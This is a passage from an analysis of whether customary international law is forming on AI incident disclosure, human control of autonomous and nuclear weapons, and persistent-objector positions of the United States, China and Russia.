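For lesser incidents like the Medicare breach, a duty to disclose is less developed than a duty to test. Several governments require or carry out some testing, but there is no well-known case of one government formally warning another about an AI incident. The reporting laws don't create that practice, because they only require reports to a regulator. Governments can contact one another through a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, which the UN launched in 2024, and Just Security argues that the UN's cyber norms already apply to AI agents acting online. But both the directory and the norms are voluntary, so using them would not show *opinio juris*.

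A protest could begin to change this. If an AI agent caused serious damage in Australia and the United States had known about it for a week, Australia could protest that customary international law required a warning as soon as American officials knew. The American reply would matter just as much. The United States would implicitly accept the duty if it argued that officials had learned of the attack only that morning, but a reply that warnings between allies are a courtesy would be evidence against the duty.

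Friendly governments share information for many reasons, so a prompt warning from the United States to Australia would be weak evidence of a legal duty to disclose. A warning to a rival would be better evidence, especially if it revealed an American company's mistake. If the United States told China that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, and explained that international law required the warning, it would provide both state practice and *opinio juris*. Australia could also add evidence through the AI legislation it plans for 2027. The bill could require its new regulator to alert any foreign government whose people are in danger, and its explanatory notes could state that this is already a duty under customary international law.

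## Is a customary limit on autonomous weapons forming?

Autonomous weapons have a much longer diplomatic record than safety testing or incident disclosure. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, and the UN General Assembly has voted on them every year since 2023. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Any army that uses one must already obey the customary law of armed conflict. The candidate rule would also require human control over attacks on people, which existing customary law does not clearly do.

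### What the law of war already requires

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy armour from using a road at night. She launches ten drones, each of which searches for vehicles that look like the enemy's and attacks them without human approval. Three customary rules apply to her, even if she serves the United States, Israel, India or Turkey, which never joined the 1977 treaty that codifies those rules.

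The rule of distinction allows a commander to attack only fighters and military objects, so she may not use drones that cannot tell a troop carrier from a school bus. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if she should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule on precautions requires her to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, to choose the method that endangers fewer civilians when she has a choice, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

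Proportionality is the hardest of the three to apply to these drones. The value of destroying one truck depends on the rest of the battle, and the commander has to weigh it when she launches. If refugees start using the road an hour later, her judgment is out of date. She can reduce the problem by confining the drones to a short stretch of road for twenty minutes, or by making sure she can recall them. Existing custom therefore already pushes armies towards some human control, and a less predictable weapon needs tighter limits.

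But if the road is closed to civilians and the drones identify armour reliably, she could comply with all three rules without approving any target. The United States accepts that people, not machines, must comply with the law. It argues that this does not require a fixed level of human control, and that good automation might spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) infers a stricter requirement from the same rules, because it thinks people can apply them only if they can predict and limit what a weapon will do.

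Autonomous weapons are harder to use lawfully against people than against equipment. An enemy tank usually remains a lawful target, but a person can stop being one in a second, because customary law also forbids attacking anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software would have to recognise raised hands through smoke, or tell a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. That difficulty is a strong practical reason against using such weapons on people today, but existing law would not rule out a weapon that could reliably make these distinctions.

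### Can the Martens clause ban a weapon?

Opponents of autonomous weapons often rely on the Martens clause, which might supply a ban where no specific rule exists. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, where delegates could not agree whether civilians who fought an occupying army were lawful fighters. Under the modern version, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

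Lawyers disagree about what those last two phrases add. On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that custom still applies where no treaty does. Britain took this view in the nuclear weapons proceedings of the 1990s, arguing that anyone who calls a weapon illegal must still find a rule that prohibits it. The United States has made much the same argument about autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks. On the widest reading, humanity and public conscience have legal force of their own, so a court could use them to ban a weapon that no treaty or custom covers. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen came close to this view in his dissent from the nuclear weapons opinion.

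The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took an intermediate position in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000. The judges denied that the clause made humanity and conscience independent sources of law, but they used it to interpret imprecise rules. They also said that the pressure of public conscience could help a custom to form even where practice was scant or inconsistent. A court that accepted this reasoning would need less practice to recognise a rule on autonomous weapons, though it would still need opinio juris. The International Law Commission's test leaves little room for relaxing the practice requirement in this way.

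The wording gives the wide reading some support, since listing humanity and conscience alongside custom would have little point if they added nothing. But in more than a century, no international court appears to have outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone. When governments decided in the 1990s that lasers designed to blind soldiers were abhorrent, they negotiated a CCW protocol rather than rely on the clause.

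Public conscience is also hard to measure. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similarly strong support in France and Germany. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, was one of the two organisations behind the poll. Even taken at face value, the result shows that people want these weapons controlled, not that they think every autonomous attack on a person should be illegal.

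### What the General Assembly voted for

The General Assembly votes on disarmament texts twice. Its First Committee, to which every UN member belongs, votes in the autumn, and the plenary votes on the same text some weeks later. The totals differ mostly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | Committee vote | Opponents in committee | Plenary vote | Opponents in plenary |
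|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Usually in December | |

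These large majorities included states from every region, but they voted mostly on procedure. In the 2023 resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The next year they arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025 they called on the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, according to Løvold, they urged the CCW to move on to negotiating an "instrument" on these weapons.

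States did not declare in any of these resolutions that using an autonomous weapon against a person is unlawful. A vote in favour shows that a government wants talks, which does not mean it accepts a rule. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 texts while opposing a binding treaty, so its later switch to voting against is weak evidence that its legal views changed. The votes against also weaken the resolutions as evidence of custom, especially because several came from countries with advanced military technology.

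### The text that states agreed in September 2026

In early September 2026, a CCW expert group in Geneva adopted a report by consensus. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed, which means that Russia and the United States did too. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", a phrase from the group's 2023 mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the mandate required the experts to work "without prejudging its nature". A government could therefore accept every element without conceding that any should be binding.

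The group did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari thinks this leaves important questions open (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording might also cover a distant sensor that could pass a target to a weapon, even if the weapon works without it. Two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a surveillance network is part of a weapon.

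The draft that states took into the final session included several prohibitions. The ICRC (2026) wanted to keep them and recommended adding the core of the candidate weapons rule, a ban on systems designed or used to target humans directly. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report did not fully reflect states' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

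### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members then had to decide, at a review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November, what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed taking until 2028.

Counts of the states that support a binding instrument vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. The *Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), reported that more than 100 states had been pushing for new law. Such figures can mix firm supporters with governments that are only open to the idea. For example, the *Guardian* counted European and NATO states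 among those expressing "support or willingness" for a protocol, but it also named Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. China also expressed support or willingness.

The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority could not outvote anyone. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and that states spent the whole week meeting informally.

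Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday, supporters of a treaty began making concessions, accepting first a vaguely defined "framework protocol" and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

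At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States will now work on this undefined instrument during 2027 and 2028.

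Russia and the United States resisted in different ways. Both had earlier preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. But diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately stalling, while American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still did not want to commit to a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate.

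The verb in a negotiating mandate matters less than the kind of document the mandate names. In 2019, Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. The Geneva mandate names only an "instrument", so governments can work on it for two years without agreeing that it should be law. Russia objected to naming prohibitions even as a goal, which makes it hard to argue that it already accepts one as customary law. The legal effect of such opposition on other states is a separate question.

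### What armies do

People fly most of the drones in the Ukraine war by remote control, although reports of the war often treat drones and autonomous weapons as the same thing, as Deen does. Many newer drones let a pilot choose a target and then steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, in case jamming cuts the radio link. A person has still selected the target, so these attacks would probably comply with the candidate rule.

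A few reports describe attacks that went further. In 2021, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in 2020. The drones were set up to attack without a data link to an operator, but the experts did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had confirmed that its drones had carried out some strikes without human involvement. These strikes were small in scale and aimed at vehicles. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself.

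The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from a manufacturer or an enemy, but it still weakens the claim that armies generally refrain from such attacks. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that these weapons were "already in use". Governments have also used automatic weapons against objects for decades. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot, because a crew would be too slow. The candidate rule would allow these guns, but their use shows that states do not object to autonomous firing in itself.

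Most national policies require some human involvement but do not specify how much. The US Defense Department issued the main American policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous systems before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous attacks on people, and the department can rewrite it.

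In 2022 Britain said it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts ones that can make some decisions within limits a commander sets. China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that it would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but the defining traits it gave include being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving up much.

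The difference between approving a targeting decision and controlling it is just as important. The American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to investigative reports that the *Guardian* cited. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty officers sharing the work would have 72 seconds. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but a rule requiring human approval would protect few people if such hurried approval satisfied it.

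### Does anyone claim a right to let machines kill?

What governments say to defend their own conduct is stronger evidence of an emerging rule than the UN votes. Hardly any government claims a right to let machines choose and kill people with no human in control. In 2019 the CCW's members, including Russia and the United States, adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. One provides that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". When journalists reported in 2024 that Israel's army had relied on a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, the army replied that its analysts had to check each target independently.

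A government that answers an accusation by insisting that people made the decisions helps to confirm a rule requiring human control, under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*. Supporters of a customary rule can also cite the military policies, the large UN majorities and the fact that countries that agree on little else reject uncontrolled killing. They can argue, too, that governments now have a reason to state their belief that humans must keep control, because technology is testing it.

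A recent conversation between the two leading AI powers seems to point the same way. On 20 November 2026, the day before the Geneva conference ended, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", where "SI" is the administration's term for superintelligence.

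That last phrase would not cover a single drone hunting a single soldier. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent was speaking on television about a conversation and did not mention a legal duty. That same week, American delegates in Geneva were reluctant to accept a binding treaty on the subject.

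Governments' denials similarly don't show that they accept a separate rule on human control. Israel's army also describes the law it follows as the ordinary law of targeting, which requires checks on targets whether or not such a rule exists. The 2019 principle is about responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, just as she is responsible for an artillery barrage. A court would need statements from governments that a lack of human control made an attack unlawful in itself, even if the weapon hit only enemy fighters. There is no well-known protest of that kind, although the reported attacks in Libya and Ukraine gave governments an opportunity to make one.

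### Does asking for a treaty concede that there is no rule?

Sceptics also argue from the Geneva talks that if around 100 governments want a treaty to prohibit certain weapons, they presumably think nothing prohibits those weapons yet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the November conference to negotiate "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which sounds like a request for new law.

This inference is often right, but states also write treaties about conduct they already consider illegal. The General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946, two years before it adopted the Genocide Convention. A treaty can define a vague duty more precisely, add inspections or make it easier to punish offenders. A government could therefore hold that custom already requires human control and still want a protocol that defines that control.

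Whether a customary limit is forming depends on what governments are asking for. Many favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Some versions would ban only weapons that could never comply with the law of war, such as those that cannot distinguish civilians. Customary law already forbids those weapons, so a government's support for banning them is evidence of existing law being applied to new technology. A general ban on autonomous attacks on people would go further, but governments usually propose it as something a future treaty should contain, so sceptics are mostly right to doubt that it is becoming customary law.

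The same distinction explains why "codify" appeared in the November drafts. To codify is to write down law that already exists, and governments that call existing law sufficient generally mean the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Codifying those rules would add no support for the claim that a rule on human control is already binding.

The evidence as a whole does not establish the candidate weapons rule. Evidence of opinio juris is stronger than for a testing rule, because governments are discussing what the law of war requires, and some describe human control as part of it. But they disagree on what that control consists of, and several of the states most able to build these weapons reject a new prohibition. State practice provides weaker support, because military powers are developing the weapons, a few have reportedly used them, and those that have held back may be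 waiting for better technology. In its nuclear-weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice weighed a similar mixture of resolutions, non-use and continued preparation, but in that case states had not used the weapons for fifty years.

### Is a narrower rule better supported?

A narrower rule would forbid only weapons designed to target people, but not those aimed at tanks or buildings with people inside. This is close to what the ICRC wants, and it would avoid arguments about crewed vehicles. It also fits the reported strikes by Saker's drones, which were against vehicles. But makers may have started with tanks because they are valuable and easier to recognise than individual soldiers, which is a technical rather than a legal reason for restraint.

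An anti-personnel mine resembles a very crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes when a person triggers it, without anyone deciding to attack that person. More than 160 states have joined the treaty that bans these mines, but restraint under a treaty is poor evidence of custom, and the trend has recently reversed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia. If European democracies want the option of using mines again, they may be slow to renounce autonomous weapons that can better discriminate between targets.

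A rule that only a human may decide to launch nuclear weapons has better support. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have therefore endorsed the principle. If Bessent described the 2026 understanding accurately, it must also cover nuclear launch, since no military action is more "major". The United States would then have held this position under two very different administrations.

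This rule also shares several features that helped the space rules form quickly. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, the rule can be stated in one sentence, and none of the nine would benefit from a rival's software starting a war by mistake. No country is known to have let a machine decide whether to use them. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if a nuclear strike had destroyed the leadership, but by most accounts people in a bunker still had to act. Russia has made no equally clear public promise about human control.

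Other governments cannot inspect a nuclear command system, however, so they have to rely on what its owner says. The owners have also been careful to describe human control as policy. In February 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI that included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but it dropped that sentence from the version other countries endorsed in November. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

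The practice may well exist, but states do not yet accept it as a legal obligation (opinio juris). A rule among only the nuclear-armed states would be easier to establish than a general one, provided all nine accepted it as law. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control, but neither government said it owed the other a duty. If one of them later let software order a launch, the other could cite a broken assurance, but would struggle to show from the 2024 statement alone that customary law had been broken.

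## Could the United States, China or Russia block a rule or stay outside it?

A customary rule cannot form if enough states oppose it, or if the states most involved in the activity do, because there is then no general practice accepted as law. If only a few states oppose it, the rule can still form and bind every state except persistent objectors, which are states that clearly and consistently objected while the rule was forming.

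A government can try to block a rule and also refuse to be bound by it if it forms anyway. The International Law Commission gives the example of the territorial sea, the belt of coastal water under a state's control. Some states opposed an emerging rule that let this belt extend 12 nautical miles. They may have hoped to make three, four or six miles the general limit, and they did not intend to respect wider claims if they failed. They eventually dropped their objections as part of a larger bargain on the law of the sea.

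### How a state stays outside a rule

If the United States did not want to be bound by an emerging rule requiring states to have frontier models tested, it would have to meet the requirements for objectors in Conclusion 15 of the Commission's guide.

A state that wanted to stay outside a rule would have to object while the rule was still forming, preferably as early as possible. An objection made after the rule exists has no effect. Because no one announces when a custom becomes binding, a government that waits may object too late.

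Under the United Nations commentary, a state must also show unambiguously that it does not accept the emerging rule or does not intend to be bound by it. The objection needs no special form and can be made in words without matching conduct. Conduct alone is not enough, according to Green in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*. A government that let companies release untested models and never mentioned international law would therefore not be a persistent objector.

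Other states must know about the objection, so a memo that stays inside the State Department would not count. The United States would then have to keep objecting, before and after the rule formed. It would not need to respond on every occasion, but it would have to speak up whenever its silence might suggest it had changed its mind. If it dropped the objection, the rule would bind it from then on. In a dispute, the United States would have to prove it had done all this.

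Even an objection that meets every requirement may fail against a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. The International Law Commission left this question open in 2018, but its 2022 conclusions on peremptory norms state that the persistent objector rule does not apply to them. In the *Domingues* case of 2002, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected the United States' objections to a ban on executing people for crimes they had committed as children, because it found that the ban was a peremptory norm. None of the candidate AI rules is close to this status, which requires states as a whole to accept that a rule allows no exceptions.

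### Norway's coast

The usual authority for the persistent objector rule is the Anglo-Norwegian *Fisheries* case of 1951. Norway had drawn straight lines between points along its jagged coast and measured its fishing zone outwards from them, which kept British trawlers out of waters they wanted to fish. Britain argued that custom limited lines across the mouth of a bay to ten miles. The International Court of Justice found no such rule. It added that the rule would in any case "appear to be inapplicable as against Norway" because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

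The Court's remark about Norway is weak support for a legal doctrine, because the Court had already decided that there was no rule for Norway to be exempt from. It also did not say that a state must object before a rule forms. Bradley and Gulati (2010), in *Withdrawing from International Custom*, point out that Norway itself had argued for something closer to a general right to opt out. The other decision that lawyers cite, the *Asylum* judgment of 1950, has the same weakness. The Court had already found no regional custom on asylum when it briefly added that such a custom could not have bound Peru, which had stayed out of the relevant conventions.

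### A model objection

Governments have since become much better at writing objections. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States, Britain and France, which had boycotted the negotiations, issued a joint statement the same day saying that they would never join the treaty and that their legal obligations would not change. They also rejected any claim that the treaty "reflects or in any way contributes to the development of customary international law" (quoted in Rietiker 2017, *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or "Much Ado About Nothing?"*).

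The statement is public, explicitly mentions customary law and makes clear what the three governments refuse to accept. They issued it more than three years before the treaty entered into force. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018, which the UK government published. The United States, China and Russia therefore all know how to object to a custom when they want to.

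The UK government went further in its own statement, rejecting any argument that the treaty could develop custom binding "on the UK or on other non-parties". A persistent objector can exempt only itself, so the reference to other non-parties makes sense only as an attempt to stop the rule from forming.

Rietiker thinks the joint statement has limited legal effect, because objectors cannot prevent others from creating a rule and because using nuclear weapons may violate peremptory norms. He is right that a persistent objector has no veto, but the nuclear powers also oppose a ban through their practice. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that continued reliance on nuclear deterrence had prevented a customary ban from emerging, and these states still rely on it.

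### How often has objecting worked?

In 1985 the American lawyer Ted Stein reported that, apart from *Asylum* and *Fisheries*, he could find no author who gave an example of a state claiming or granting an exemption on this basis. The Court found no rule in either case, so there was no example of a state escaping a custom that would otherwise have bound it. Bradley and Gulati thought little had changed by 2010.

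Green disagrees. He studied state practice for six years and concluded in a 2016 book that states have invoked the rule, and recognised the resulting exemptions, often enough to show that it exists. His examples include Britain's objections to the ban on reprisals against civilians in wartime. He finds that states are using the rule more this century, though still not very often. Governments also seem comfortable with it. In their comments to the Commission, none opposed including the rule, and Switzerland endorsed it while noting that it had never used the rule itself.

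The main practical difficulty for an objecting state is staying consistent. Green finds that a single explicit statement accepting the rule appears to be enough to end a state's objection, and cites Turkey's position on landmines. In 1903, an arbitrator applied similar reasoning in a dispute over property that revolutionaries had seized in Venezuela. He accepted that any nation may dissent from a rule of international law, but held Venezuela to the rule because it had previously accepted responsibility for the revolutionaries' acts.

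In her 2022 article *The Persistent Objector Doctrine*, Yeini argues that lawyers now treat so many things as contradicting a state's objection, including votes, court rulings and even silence, that it has become "virtually impossible" to qualify as a persistent objector. She also worries that this encourages governments to take more extreme positions than they otherwise would. She proposes counting only behaviour that logically contradicts the objection and reflects the state's real position. The choice of test could matter a great deal for AI, because a government might deny any legal duty to have models tested while urging its companies to test them. Those positions are logically consistent, but under a looser test the government's opponents could use its support for testing against its objection.

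### Could a state leave after the rule has formed?

A government that missed its chance to object cannot withdraw from the rule later. It can break the rule or agree to a treaty that replaces it between the states that join. The United States and China could set aside a customary testing duty between themselves by treaty, but they would still owe it to all other states.

Bradley and Gulati think this is too strict and would let states leave at least some customs by giving public notice. They observe that states can leave many treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on three months' notice. It seems odd to make it harder to leave a customary rule, which nobody negotiated or ratified, than a treaty. They also show that several eighteenth-century writers accepted withdrawal from custom. They think the stricter approach may have become dominant around 1900 partly because Western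 powers wanted to bind new states to rules those states had not helped to make.

Their practical argument is that legal systems usually make a rule hard to escape only if it was also hard to create, as with constitutions. Custom forms through a vague process, yet states cannot leave it, so bad rules may last too long. This is a serious concern for AI, where a definition of "frontier model" can be out of date within a year or two.

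Two replies followed in the same journal in 2011. *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law* rejected the comparison with treaties and objected that the proposal would let a state abandon even a rule it had originally approved. *Withdrawing from International Custom: Terrible Food, Small Portions* argued that the proposal would change little, and that any change it did make would reduce the value of custom.

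If states could easily withdraw from an AI testing rule, a government would be most tempted to leave when one of its companies was close to overtaking a foreign rival, which is also when other countries would most want the tests to continue. Green notes that only a small minority of writers support a right to object after a rule has formed, and the Commission has rejected it.

### Who is specially affected?

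Whether opposition can block a rule depends partly on which states oppose it, because the North Sea judgment requires the practice behind a new rule to include that of specially affected states. The sixteen conclusions do not use the phrase "specially affected", but the United Nations commentary calls these states' participation "an indispensable factor to be taken into account" and adds that the term does not refer to states' relative power. The United States therefore cannot claim a special say over AI simply because it has the largest economy or military.

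The commentary's examples are more helpful than its definition. For a rule on navigation, lawyers should look at coastal states and the states where ships are registered, and for a rule on foreign investment, at the states investors come from and the states where they invest. Both examples include the states where the activity happens and the states it comes from.

Scholars have used the same idea to dispute the assumption that only rich or well-armed states qualify as specially affected. Heller's *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) found that neither the Court nor legal scholars had developed the doctrine systematically, and concluded that a coherent version would give countries in the Global South significant power over custom. Sulaiman's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (2025) also argues that these countries can use the doctrine to gain more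 influence. Rietiker argues that states without nuclear weapons may be specially affected because their populations have lived for decades under the threat that such weapons would be used.

For AI, both the states that host frontier developers and the states exposed to harm can claim to be specially affected. But exposure can be so widespread that it hardly distinguishes one state from another. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, almost every country would be at risk. The claim would be easier to defend for a narrower group, such as countries whose public systems AI agents have already broken into, like Australia, or countries with too few laboratories and hospitals to contain an outbreak.

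Host states and exposed states also contribute different evidence. Only a host state can show that it makes frontier developers at home test their models. A country without a frontier developer can restrict foreign models, protest or state its view of the law, but much of the practice behind a testing rule would have to come from the hosts. If the United States and China both refused to require tests, a large share of the world's leading models would fall outside the practice, and it would be hard to call the practice general. Their ability to block the rule comes from hosting the developers, so much of it would pass to Canada if the leading companies moved there.

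The weapons rule would specially affect both the states whose armies have autonomous weapons and the countries where those weapons are used. Under the disclosure rule, the hosts would usually have the information and the other states would need it, so a court that considered only the hosts would miss half of the relationship the rule was meant to govern.

The Commission does not give specially affected states a formal veto, and it does not say what happens when they disagree. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* discusses the American position on wartime reprisals. The United States would probably qualify as a persistent objector, but lawyers would also consider its dissent earlier, when deciding whether a general rule exists. If the United States rejected an AI testing rule while China, Britain, France and most other governments accepted it as law, a court might find that the rule had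 formed but did not bind the United States. If China rejected it too, a court would probably find that no rule had formed.

### The United States: rejecting global governance

American officials have rejected international control of AI in broad terms. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He was objecting to other countries' laws and made no claim about what customary international law requires.

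That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But custom can form without any central body. The day before, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, so the administration was not rejecting every international rule that involves AI.

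In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate objected to the UN as the forum, saying that AI governance was not a matter for it to dictate. Later that month, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but the United States endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration.

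None of these statements would make the United States a persistent objector to a testing or disclosure rule for AI. A government lawyer could argue that "global governance" includes every kind of international rule, but the Commission asks for an unambiguous refusal, like the one in the 2017 nuclear statement. The United States has had little reason to issue such a refusal for AI, since no government has yet claimed that a testing or disclosure rule exists.

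The same statements are still useful evidence against an emerging rule. Given those statements and the voluntary framework in its June 2026 executive order, it would be difficult to count the United States among the states that accept a duty to test.

The American record on autonomous weapons is less consistent. The United States first supported and later opposed the General Assembly's resolutions, but these were mainly about talks, so it neither accepted nor clearly rejected a ban by voting on them. The understanding that Trump reportedly reached with Xi Jinping in November 2026 would be a bigger problem for the United States than those votes if it objected to a rule requiring human control of major military decisions.

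### China: supporting governance without accepting a duty

China has taken nearly the opposite public position on global governance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government published an action plan that supports a leading role for the UN. Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. China also voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed.

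These statements neither reject a legal rule, a forum or a treaty nor accept a duty to test frontier models or disclose incidents. A government can want a new organisation because it would gain influence there, and still expect to decide for itself what its companies must do. In July 2025, China and the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN that also respects national sovereignty and each country's own regulations. The reference to sovereignty is much too general to count as an objection to a detailed testing rule, though China could later cite it against one.

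China has been more reluctant about military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending supported a non-binding declaration, but China and the United States did not. Declining to sign a voluntary text does not show that a state rejects a legal rule, particularly if it gives no legal reason.

China would therefore have no exemption if an AI rule formed soon and China had said nothing more. Its friendly tone might even be a disadvantage, because other states could reasonably interpret later silence as agreement. But China could still help block a testing rule without objecting, by continuing to require assessments that mostly check for unlawful content.

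### Russia: a clearer record on weapons

Russia has said less about frontier models than the United States or China, and it hosts none of the leading developers. It joined the 2025 BRICS statement and voted for the UN's scientific panel, so it does not share the American objection to discussing AI governance at the UN. It also favours binding agreements on cyber operations. Russia made no well-known statement in 2025 or 2026 rejecting a customary duty to test models or disclose incidents.

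On autonomous weapons, Russia comes closer than the United States or China to meeting the test for a persistent objector. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on these weapons or for adapting the law of war to them. It has voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on them every year, and in Geneva it reportedly resisted naming prohibitions even as a goal.

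This record is public, early and so far fairly consistent, but it leaves doubt about whether Russia is objecting to a customary rule or only to a treaty. A state can oppose a new treaty without denying that a custom binds it, for example because it thinks existing law already covers the subject. Russia could remove most of the doubt with one sentence stating that it does not accept any customary rule against autonomous attacks on people and will not be bound by one. It would then have to repeat the objection when necessary and avoid contradicting it.

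Russia's opposition would affect a weapons rule much more than a testing rule. Russia could probably not block a testing rule that the United States, China and most other countries accepted, so it would have to object if it wanted to stay outside. But it is fighting a war in which both sides are developing increasingly autonomous drones, so its practice would be hard to ignore in any assessment of what armies do. If the United States also continued to oppose a weapons ban, the two countries might prevent a general rule from forming, in which case neither would need an exemption.

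## How could states turn practice into law, and what would they gain?

For both testing and disclosure, the scarcest evidence of a customary rule is a government saying that international law requires what it does. Governments could choose to make such statements, and most ways of doing so need no one else's consent. However, a government that publicly states a rule should expect others to hold it to that rule.

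### Stating the law

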